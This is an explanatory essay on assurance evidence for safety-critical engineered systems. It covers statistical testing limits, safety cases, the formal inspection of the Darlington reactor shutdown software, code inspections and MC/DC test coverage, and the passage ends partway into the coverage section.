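# Safety evidence for conventionally engineered machines: specification, inspection, coverage, failure analysis and worst-case bounds

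## Two kinds of safety evidence, and why testing is not enough

Safety engineering deals with machines whose malfunction can kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, trains, cars and medical devices. Before such a machine enters service, its maker usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Engineers call this work assurance, which means giving justified reasons to believe that a system will not fail dangerously more often than a stated limit. The evidence can come from watching the machine run or from examining its construction. When the machine contains a computer and the limit is strict, watching it run provides far too little evidence, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the shortfall.

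A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work as a search for hazards, followed by safety requirements, design, checking and certification. A failure is a departure from required behaviour, and a fault is its cause. Random faults come from parts wearing out or breaking, such as a cracked sensor on one aircraft. Systematic faults are design mistakes, such as a wrong line of code in a flight computer, and every copy of the machine contains them from the day it is delivered.

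Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures before deployment from operating experience and industry databases (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*). They can also improve reliability by duplicating parts. If a part fails on one flight in a thousand and its twin fails independently at the same rate, both fail on one flight in a million. Running two copies of the same program does not protect against design mistakes, because both go wrong on the same input. Having separate teams write separate versions helps, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites experiments in which the improvement fell well short of what independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the other.

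Software can have a failure rate even though, as Butler and Finelli concede in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order. Occasionally one of them triggers a design mistake, so over time the failures look like a random process with a rate.

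### The one-in-a-billion target

The best-known limit on that rate comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such a condition must have an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less. The limits for less severe conditions are higher, at about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. The limit for catastrophic conditions is based on the requirement that the event should not happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to roughly the same figure.

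The target is reasonable given how much a fleet flies. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, which comes to 100 million flight hours at about 3,300 hours a year each. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure somewhere in the fleet is about 0.1, and the system is likely to be one of many on board. The FAA uses the figure to supplement engineering judgement, not to replace it. Designers must still assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

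### The arithmetic of testing

One way to check whether a system meets its failure-rate target is to run it for a long time. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and suppose the system has run for n hours without failing, which is the best possible test result. We can then find the value of λ at which a run of that length would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. This is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and statisticians call it the rule of three. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the rule in reverse to find how many failure-free hours a given claim needs.

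| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which updates an observer's prior belief about the failure rate λ using the test results. If the observer starts with no information and treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance of a further t hours without failure after n failure-free hours is n/(n + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of no failure is one half over the next 1,000 hours, one in eleven over the next 10,000, and about one in a million over the next billion. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or 114,155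 years. Bloomfield and Rushby round this to 115,000 years and add that even testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century.

Butler and Finelli arrive at the same figure by asking how long one would expect to wait for the first failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, so ten copies on test would produce their first failure after 114,155 years on average. The choice of method makes some difference. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that when no failures have been observed, different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. But Littlewood and Strigini say that such differences cannot remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

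One way round the problem is to find and fix faults during the test and extrapolate from the improvement. But faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain take longer and longer to appear. In the testing of one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total time on test after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to six experimental programs and estimated that reaching the last necessary repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

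The other way is to test faster than real time, but how much this helps depends on the machine. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives only one input a day in service, 1.32 years of testing would reach Butler and Finelli's target, by their calculation. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed gains nothing. This is one reason a protection system that acts only on rare demands, such as a reactor shutdown system, is a much better candidate for statistical testing than an autopilot. Cheap computing has also helped. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive testing on emulators has become feasible, but observe that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment can be trusted.

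That doubt is serious because the formulas hold only if the test inputs are a random sample from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet in service. "Using it a lot" does not produce such a sample. Ladkin describes software that a particular combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, in which it does not perform its critical function. An operating history without that combination may show no failures, but the software will fail repeatedly for a new customer whose inputs differ from that history only by including the combination.

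The tester also needs an oracle, a dependable way to judge whether each result is right. The tester must detect every failure, including those that another failure masks. Finally, the future must resemble the past, so the analyst has to rule out slow changes such as data accumulating in memory. Ladkin thinks these conditions can be met for a protection system that returns to a known starting state after each demand, but are nearly impossible to meet for an operating system. In practice, according to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the rate required in aviation is at least 100,000 times lower.

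### What examining the design adds

The even bet applies when there is no other information, but engineers usually have some because they can read the design. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if a reviewer is 95% confident after a thorough examination that the system contains no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. In this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, the reviewer states only the belief they can defend, here the 95%, and assumes whatever is least favourable to the claim about the remaining 5%.

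A small calculation shows the effect. If a faulty system would fail at rate λ, the chance of surviving 10n more hours after n clean ones is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)).

A very high failure rate λ would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one in the next 10n hours. Even at the worst value in between, the chance of getting through those hours without a failure is about 96%, compared with the uninformed observer's estimate of one in eleven.

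But most of that 96% comes from the examination. Without testing, the chance would already be at least 95%, and the test only reduces the doubt from 5% to about 3.6%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, and so essentially has to believe in the million at the outset. The argument therefore depends on whether the 95% is justified. A development method's track record is not enough to justify it. Starting from ignorance, an observer who has seen n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 95% takes eighteen successes out of eighteen. Success here means ultra-high reliability in the finished product, which nobody can observe in a reasonable time, so the confidence has to come from the particular design.

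Given such confidence, an assessor can also spread the claim over time. When an aircraft type enters service there are few copies, and the first year may involve only 100,000 flight hours. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing cover that, or about fourteen months on a single machine. The first year's clean operation then supports a claim about a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises the practice when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and also because it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby grant the second point, since a one-year claim allows a higher failure rate than a two-year claim. They answer that the early risk is still tolerable and that good experience then lowers the estimate further. This seems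 right about whether the risk is acceptable, but the first passengers still carry more of it. The answer also depends wholly on the prior confidence. If the examination was poor, the first year of service is in effect a test that was impractical to run beforehand.

### Structural and behavioural evidence

Structural evidence comes from examining the design, code or parts of a system, while behavioural evidence comes from running the system on some inputs and observing what it does. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, use four categories that fit this division fairly well. Testing and field experience are behavioural, and analysis and review are structural. Some tools have features of both. Test coverage measures such as MC/DC require running the program, but the result shows which parts of the code the tests exercised.

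Structural evidence is attractive because the result of a sound analysis holds for every possible run, not only for the inputs that somebody tested, provided the analysis's model and stated assumptions are correct. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that the physical product may differ. A proof can also contain a mistake, and discovering the mistake does not show whether the true failure rate is high or low.

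Ladkin gives an example of structural reasoning going wrong. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. It had no function that needed a location, the developer had tried to exclude any such dependency, and the software used no library known to rely on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A simple behavioural test had refuted the structural argument. Each kind of evidence can catch errors that the other misses, although the arithmetic means that claims at 10⁻⁹ must rely mostly on structural evidence.

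Industry standards require developers to produce more evidence for more dangerous systems. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts programs into levels A to E according to the worst consequence of a failure. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them require an independent checker. IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. ISO 26262, which covers cars, assigns levels A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

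The extra work at the higher levels may not produce the lower failure rates. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, stated explicitly that a software level did not imply any failure rate. The safety researcher John McDermid, quoted by Habli and colleagues, found that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for the higher levels produce software that fails less. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they could claim after following the practices for a given SIL. They argued that good practice provides evidence that faults are absent, and that the standards do not clearly distinguish this from evidence that the failure rate is below a particular number.

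### Safety cases and the second reviewer

A safety case is an attempt to explain why the required activities make a particular system safe, which a checklist of those activities leaves unstated. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) defines it as documented evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It consists of claims about the system, evidence (the facts that support the claims), and argument (the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims). This structure goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who insisted that people state the general rule that justifies a step from fact to conclusion.

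A safety claim for a reactor protection system might be that whenever any two temperature readings exceed the limit, the output goes to "trip" and the reactor shuts down. An engineer can support this claim by testing the assembled system, or by splitting the claim into smaller ones and supporting each by analysis. The smaller claims might be, for instance, that each input channel has a certain accuracy and that a broken channel ends up in a known state. Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, such as a proof or a calculation of execution time, to statistical ones, and they rank arguments from compliance with procedures or from staff experience last. They also say that the link between evidence and claim is often tenuous in the software safety cases they meet.

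Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into four parts. The first is to validate the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its environment. This part relies heavily on experience and is the most prone to error. The other three are checks of what they call intent, correctness and innocuity. The intent check is whether the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do, captures the requirements. In the reactor example, somebody must show that "any two readings above the limit" amounts to "shut down when the core is too hot", given where the sensors sit. The correctness check is whether the code and hardware do what the specification states. The innocuity check is whether anything else in the machine could do harm. For example, if a programmer installs a whole mathematical library to get a few trigonometric functions, somebody has to show that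 the rest of it is harmless. The behavioural record is of limited help with this last check, because code that nobody asked for may never run during the tests.

Written out like this, an argument is open to inspection by people who did not make it. A portable argument is one whose steps a second competent reviewer can repeat or contest from the same documents, without relying on the first reviewer's judgement. That requires at least four things:

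- Both reviewers need the same documents, in the same versions: specification, code, test records, component data.
- The steps must be repeatable, so that the same analysis of the same code gives the same result.
- The assumptions must be on paper. The FAA asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques for this sort of reason, and the GPS case shows what an unexamined assumption can hide.
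- The reviewers must accept the same rules of inference. If one of them thinks that following the SIL 4 practices establishes a failure rate and the other does not, they can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts.

Behavioural evidence can be portable, and structural evidence may not be. A second reviewer can rerun a logged test or recompute 3/n without trusting anybody's judgement. A manual design review is structural, but it may leave little record beyond a signature. Hawkins and Kelly describe such reviews as subjective and not repeatable, and say that analysis without a formal method may not be repeatable either. Portability therefore has to be tested, which can be done by giving two competent teams the same documents and having them work separately. If the argument is portable, they should produce the same findings or disagree at a step that both can identify. If their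 findings differ and neither team can find the reason in the documents, the verdict depended on the people who reached it.

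## Specification and inspection: the Darlington nuclear shutdown computers

In 1989 the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had separate teams compare the software that shuts down its newest reactors with a written specification, one subprogram at a time. The software was complete, and the utility had tested it extensively. But the utility had no operating licence, because the regulator did not know how to judge whether such software was safe enough.

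Each of the four reactors at the Darlington station, east of Toronto, has two shutdown systems, SDS1 and SDS2, whose only function is to stop ("trip") the reactor when measurements go outside set limits. SDS1 drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. SDS2 injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator, the heavy water around the fuel. Each system has three channels, each with its own computer, and trips the reactor when two of the three signal a trip. SDS1 and SDS2 use different makes of computer and different programming languages. They were the first software-based nuclear safety systems in Canada, according to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011).

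The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had told Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it had no objection in principle to computers in this role, but it had no experience of judging them. Asmis's *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* describes the problem from inside the AECB. The staff had a list of accidents that the shutdown systems must handle, but they did not know how software fails or how often, whether the usual defences such as duplication would help, or how to measure software reliability. Experience with physical structures was little help. Engineers can expect a containment building that survives a test at 1.15 times its design pressure to hold at every lower pressure, but a program that handles two nearly identical inputs correctly may still fail on one in between.

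In 1987 the AECB brought in David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on all sides of the dispute that followed. Parnas concluded that the documents were too poor for anyone to review the software properly. He recommended a redesign based on information hiding, a method he had invented that keeps each decision likely to change within one part of the program. Ontario Hydro and AECL, the company that developed the systems, refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that rewriting it could introduce new mistakes.

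The target was modest by aviation standards, since each system could be unavailable for up to a thousandth of the time. By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free trials on randomly chosen accidents would support a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. But somebody has to judge the result of each trial. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see the results of one test, he found a discrepancy in them. The staff were processing the results by hand and were several months behind.

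In January 1989, when the station was nearly ready to start, Parnas proposed inspecting the existing code to resolve the deadlock.

### The inspection, step by step

The work began with a reference document for each shutdown system. A small group at AECL wrote down the required behaviour in mathematical tables, using the existing requirements and design documents and the knowledge of reactor specialists. Wassyng and Lawford report in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* that Parnas advised writing this document without reference to the code. Otherwise the group might have described what the program did instead of what it should do.

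A team at Ontario Hydro then worked from the code. For each subprogram they derived a program-function table, which gives the outputs directly in terms of the inputs. Suppose a subprogram adds two readings a and b, stores the sum, halves it and compares the half with a limit. The table omits the stored sum and needs only two rows: trip if (a + b)/2 exceeds the limit, and do not trip otherwise. Real subprograms were more complicated. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, who did this work at Ontario Hydro, shows one with 34 executable lines whose tables would fill about 21 pages.

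A second team, independent of the people who had derived the tables from the code, compared those tables with the reference document. The team first had to match each quantity in the specification with a variable in the program, and often had to rewrite tables so that the two sets were in the same form. They did all this by hand.

Some mathematical differences did not affect behaviour, so analysts had to examine each one. Ontario Hydro's safety division then decided how to handle the real discrepancies, and the developers changed the code only where a discrepancy could affect safety.

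Finally, the utility and AECL presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the regulator, spent a month or two learning the notation. He then wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro wherever his result differed from theirs. This comes close to a portable argument, because he could point to the step where he disagreed.

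The participants disagreed about what the inspection had found. In *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas (2005) reports 218 discrepancies at a nuclear plant after six years of careful testing, and writes of "serious errors" in Darlington programs that people had tested for years. The head of the AECL group told Craigen and colleagues that there were no major discrepancies and that the proofs had added little beyond convincing the regulator. Ontario Hydro and AECL both maintained that no one had found a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues concluded that safety was at issue in a few instances and that the developers changed the code.

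A discrepancy is any mismatch with the specification, whether or not it could prevent a shutdown. The 218 discrepancies are therefore good evidence that years of testing had left many mismatches undetected, but little evidence of how dangerous the software was. The tables let both sides agree that a difference existed, but deciding whether it mattered still took judgement about the reactor.

### How a function table works

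One published table from the later redesign specifies the neutron-overpower setpoint, the neutron reading above which the system trips the reactor. Operators can request one of three special setpoints for unusual operating conditions: "low power", "abnormal 2" and "abnormal 1". Wassyng and Lawford give the rule as follows, with names slightly simplified here.

| Condition | Setpoint |
|---|---|
| Low power requested | Low-power value |
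| Low power cancelled, abnormal 2 requested | Abnormal-2 value |
| Low power cancelled, abnormal 2 cancelled, abnormal 1 requested | Abnormal-1 value |
| Low power cancelled, abnormal 2 cancelled, abnormal 1 cancelled | Normal value |

The conditions in a proper table must be disjoint and complete. Disjoint means that no two conditions can be true at once, so the table never gives two answers. Complete means that at least one condition is always true, so the table always gives an answer. In symbols, for conditions c₁ to cₙ, cᵢ AND cⱼ is false whenever i ≠ j, and c₁ OR c₂ OR … OR cₙ is true.

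Counting is enough to check this example. Three requests, each either made or cancelled, have eight combinations. The top row covers the four in which low power is requested, the next row covers two, and the last two rows cover one each. These add up to eight, and no combination appears twice because each row applies only when the requests that decide the rows above it are cancelled. The table is therefore complete.

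"Requested" and "cancelled" need definitions too, and these come from a second table. Each request has an ON button and an OFF button.

| ON button | OFF button | Abnormal-1 setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

Without the bottom row, the conditions cover only three of the four combinations. Joining them with OR gives "the buttons are not both pressed", which is not always true, so a reader can tell exactly which case is missing without running the program. In ordinary code the gap would be much harder to see, because the computer would still do something when an operator pressed both buttons, perhaps keep the old setpoint. A tester would notice only by trying that combination and knowing what should happen.

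The disjointness rule requires that no two rows apply at once. If an engineer writes "ON pressed: requested" and "OFF pressed: cancelled" as separate rows, pressing both buttons makes both rows apply, with opposite results. The published table resolves this conflict in favour of the request, but neither rule determines whether that is the right choice. A reactor engineer has to decide that, based on which setpoint is safer.

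### From the plant to the program and back

These tables describe buttons and setpoints, while a program handles only numbers in memory. Parnas's four-variable model connects the two. It uses four sets of quantities: the monitored quantities in the plant, M; the inputs that the software reads, I; the outputs that it writes, O; and the controlled quantities in the plant, C. The sensors turn M into I, by a function called IN. The software turns I into O (SOF), and the output hardware turns O into C (OUT). The requirements, REQ, state directly what C should be for each M. The system is correct if

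REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN,

where the functions on the right apply in turn, starting with IN. The software may also use stored values from earlier moments, which the full version of the model includes.

Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, follow one temperature through part of this chain. The coolant is at 500.3 kelvin. A sensor turns this into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2785, which fits a five-volt range divided into 4,096 steps. The software converts 2785 back into 500 kelvin for its calculations. Because these conversions lose some precision, in this case 0.3 kelvin, the equation can hold only within stated tolerances.

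The model also separates claims that need different evidence. An analyst can establish SOF by reading code. IN and OUT describe physical equipment, so checking them means calibrating the sensor and testing that the output hardware responds. If the sensor drifts, the reactor can fail to trip even though SOF is exactly as specified. Even the strictest comparison of code with specification therefore depends partly on measurements.

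The specification in the 1989 inspection used the software's own inputs and outputs. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that he would have preferred physical quantities. If a specification starts from a software value such as 2785, somebody else has to show that it means 500 kelvin.

### The licence and the redesign

The AECB allowed the station to run at 1% power in November 1989, after the SDS1 inspection, and at full power in February 1990, after the SDS2 inspection. In its letter, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". The initial licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the regulator feared it could not judge the safety of even a modest change without repeating the whole verification, so it required a redesign to make the software easier to maintain.

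For the redesign, engineers listed the changes they expected and confined each one to a single module, as Parnas had advised. They specified constants as ranges and verified the design for each whole range, so a later change within a range would need no new proof. The redesigned SDS1 program had about 60 modules containing 280 access programs, the subprograms through which one module uses another. It had about 40,000 lines, including comments, and handled 84 inputs from the plant and 27 outputs to it.

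The engineers also split the checking into two steps. In 1989 the analysts had to work back from the code almost all the way to the requirements in a single step. In the redesign, the design was checked against the requirements, and the code was checked against the design. Comparing the code with the design was straightforward because the developers had written most of the code directly from tables.

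Software helped the engineers compare the designs with the requirements. Lawford and Wassyng report that a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified roughly 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the designs. The engineers could rerun these proofs overnight after any change. They also did all the tool-supported work by hand, because the regulator gave little credit for using a tool if a fault in it might let an error through.

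### Auditing a slice

The regulator reviewed only part of the new software in detail, rather than repeating the full 1989 exercise. It agreed in principle to Ontario Hydro's written procedures, and its staff stayed in touch as the company developed them. After the work was finished, the regulator chose a slice of the system to review. The developers could not predict which slice it would be, so doing careful work on only a few modules would not have been enough. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this approach as a model for certification, provided the people and the process have already passed inspection.

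Such an audit is a good test of whether the developers followed the process, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous fault. Suppose the auditor picks 28 of the 280 access programs at random and notices every fault in them. If the developers did careless work on a tenth of the 280 programs, the auditor has a better than 95% chance of catching at least one bad program. If only one program is faulty, the chance of catching it is 10%.

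A slice audit examines the software's structure, but it is still a sample. The argument for the other 252 programs is that the same people checked them in the same way, which assumes that the slice is typical. Rerunning the machine proofs avoids this assumption for the blocks they cover, and Lawford and Wassyng point out that such tools let an auditor check everything.

### Ordinary code inspection

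Most software inspections are much lighter. They are usually modelled on a formal procedure that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s. His 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a team of about four people. A trained moderator, preferably from another project, runs the meeting. The other members are the designer, the coder who turned the design into a program, and a tester.

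The procedure has five steps. The team gets an overview of the program, and then each member studies the material alone. At the inspection meeting, a reader, usually the coder, explains the material in ordinary words and covers every branch at least once. The others look for errors, and the moderator records them but does not let the group design solutions. The author then reworks the material, and the moderator checks that every problem has been fixed. If the rework affects more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all the material again. A meeting covers about 150 lines of systems code an hour and lasts no more than two hours, because people find fewer errors after that.

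In one systems programming case that Fagan reports, design and code inspections held before anyone ran the program found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. In a business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so inspections had found 82% of the known errors. In another comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in looser group "walk-throughs". These are individual cases from projects that used his method, and Fagan warns that they do not represent every situation. The percentages also count only errors that somebody eventually found.

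At Fagan's rates, a team of four could prepare for and inspect 26,000 lines, roughly the size of the two original Darlington programs together, in about 1,500 person-hours. That is less than one person-year, while the Darlington inspection took 35. The extra effort went into writing a mathematical description of the code to replace the reader's spoken paraphrase. A colleague who hears "now it checks the buttons" may not notice a missing case, but a gap in a table breaks the completeness rule. The tables also remain after the inspection, so another person can check the inspector's work. Parnas regards this as a main advantage over conventional reviews, in which nobody checks the reviewer's approval. Fagan's inspections also leave written reports, but these list the errors found and do not show why the rest of the code is right.

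An inspection that finds 82% of known errors is very useful in commercial development, where developers deal with the rest during testing and maintenance. For a shutdown system, the 18% it misses is the main concern. The Darlington method was reasonable for a small program whose failure could have severe consequences, but it would have been far too expensive for most of IBM's work.

### Cost and late checking

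Ontario Hydro had hoped to save $1 million by using computers, but Kelly concluded that it had spent more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". Elsewhere in the same talk he estimated the cost at $18 million, apparently by assuming 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Craigen and colleagues put the whole cost of the shutdown computers at about 16 million Canadian dollars, including $4 million for verification. The estimates probably count different things. The delay may have cost more than the work, since problems with the shutdown systems held up the licence by at least two or three months and each month cost $20 million in interest.

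Much of this expense came from the circumstances of the project. Craigen and colleagues attribute most of the verification cost to comparing tables by hand and learning an unfamiliar method, and the procedure kept changing during the work. Parnas thought that rewriting the software first would have reduced the verification time. Lawford and Wassyng argue that any formal method would have been just as hard to apply to finished code that wasn't designed for it. This seems right, and the redesign gives it some support, because the engineers found the later code checks much easier. But neither Lawford and Wassyng nor Wassyng and colleagues say what the redesign cost, so the size of the saving is unknown.

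Kelly's complaint about safety is harder to settle. If the inspection removed no fault that could have prevented a shutdown, it made the reactor no safer. But before the inspection, the AECB had no good grounds for believing the reactor was safe, so the work could have been necessary for the licence even if Kelly is right about the reactor. He also concedes that a developer must demonstrate correctness as well as achieve it.

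Checking at the end also cannot turn a bad design into a good one. In 1990, after one of the most thorough analyses any program had received, the regulator accepted the code's behaviour but still ordered its replacement. Wassyng and colleagues concluded that developers must design software for verification from the start. For example, each subprogram in the redesign first read all its inputs, then did its calculations, then set its outputs. If a program reread a timer during a calculation, the value might have changed, and the analyst would have to consider every possible moment of change.

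The inspection also left out parts of the system. Kelly lists the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), the kernel that ran the other software, timing and arithmetic among the real issues that the formal process ignored. Asmis replies that the translation tools had a good service record and that the regulator relied on testing to check them. The regulator concentrated on the handwritten code, where it expected the greatest risk. This is a defensible use of limited effort, but the argument for the running machine still depended on behavioural evidence. A later section describes a compiler with a machine-checked proof, which removes much of this dependence.

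### When the specification is wrong

Comparing code with a specification cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. For example, the simple pushbutton table satisfies disjointness and completeness but does not account for a jammed button. In this table, a jammed OFF button counts as "pressed", which cancels the abnormal-1 setpoint if nobody is pressing ON.

Wassyng and Lawford's more detailed table for the computer design gives each button three states: not yet held long enough to count, properly pressed, and stuck. If either button is stuck, the result is "requested". That rule covers five of the nine possible combinations and the four ordinary rows cover the rest, so this table is also complete. But its result for the jammed OFF button is the opposite of the simple table's. Completeness holds only for the states listed, so no calculation on the simple table would have shown that "stuck"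 was missing.

Precise notation can also hide a disagreement. The redesign specified a timing tolerance for each link between an input and an output. One group of engineers decided that no timing limit applied to an internal calculation that did not use the input directly. Another group decided that the tolerance for the whole link applied to it. The resulting design differed considerably from what the verifiers expected, and each side cited the mathematics to support its position. In another case, the reasons for an old decision had been lost, and the engineers carried over a requirement that later caused problems.

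Parnas and Lawford, in *The Role of Inspection in Software Quality Assurance*, accept that mathematical requirements may not capture what the designer or customer wanted, so they recommend inspecting the requirements document as well. Parnas suggests giving reviewers questions that they cannot answer with just "OK". For instance, reviewers might have to identify every error case and explain why there can be no others. A reviewer answering this question about the pushbuttons would have a fair chance of considering that one could jam.

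This works only if the people who understand the reactor can read the specification. The original 1989 tables were so dense that domain experts found them nearly unreadable when the engineers later tried to use them for requirements. The engineers then replaced many of the symbols with phrases such as "low power setpoint is requested" and defined each phrase exactly in a separate table. A newcomer to the method suggested turning the tables sideways so that people could read them from left to right, and this also helped.

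These measures make it more likely that someone will spot a wrong requirement, but they are less repeatable than the check on code, where two teams comparing the same tables should get the same result. Checking that the tables describe what the reactor needs, which the previous section called the intent check, still depends on how well the reviewers know the plant. Testing helps because it can show where the physical equipment differs from its description in the specification. Lawford and Wassyng therefore insist that formal verification should not reduce testing.

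### What regulators ask for

The Canadian regulator turned the experience into standing requirements. By 2001, according to Asmis, it expected a recognised development process, qualified staff, functional and random testing, and mathematically based inspection of safety-critical software. It did not apply the same rigour to the computer that controls the reactor in normal operation, which had no formal inspection of this type because the method was too laborious for that kind of program and the separate shutdown systems provide protection if the computer fails.

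At about the same time, the International Atomic Energy Agency produced its first safety guide specifically on software, and European regulators published a common position on licensing it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *hard guidelines made for computer software*. In 2016 the agency replaced its guide with a broader one on instrumentation and control. In 2011 Wassyng and colleagues described safety cases as widely used in Britain and the rest of Europe, while the US regulator was still showing interest in them. They considered that the Darlington documents already had the substance of a safety case, but warned that there was little theory on how a regulator should trade off one kind of evidence against another.

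## Test coverage: the HETE-2 satellite's attitude control software

The Darlington analysts checked a program by reading all of it. Most developers rely much more on tests, so they need to know which parts of the program the tests have executed. A coverage tool records this while the tests run. The strictest measure in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the aviation standard DO-178B required from 1992 for the most critical airborne software.

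Many developers resented the requirement for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75% of respondents said the requirement was difficult to meet and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many also doubted that it found important errors. Companies rarely publish their test results, so there was little evidence either way until Dupuy and Leveson tried the method on the software that points HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (2000).

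### Four measures of coverage

Suppose a program contains the line "if (A and B) or C, then shut down". A, B and C are conditions, meaning true-or-false expressions that can't be split into smaller ones. The whole expression "(A and B) or C" is a decision. In the table below, TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

| Measure | What the tests must do | A smallest set for this line |
|---|---|---|
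| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | TTF |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | TTF, FTF |
| Condition/decision coverage | Also make every condition both true and false | TTT, FFF |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT |

The last three measures also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.

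Condition/decision coverage is easy to satisfy, though it looks thorough. The tests TTT and FFF would give the same results if the programmer had written "A and B and C", or just "A". In the test TTT, C alone is enough to make the decision true, so it masks A and B, which could have any value. MC/DC excludes such cases by requiring a pair of tests for each condition.

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
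|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

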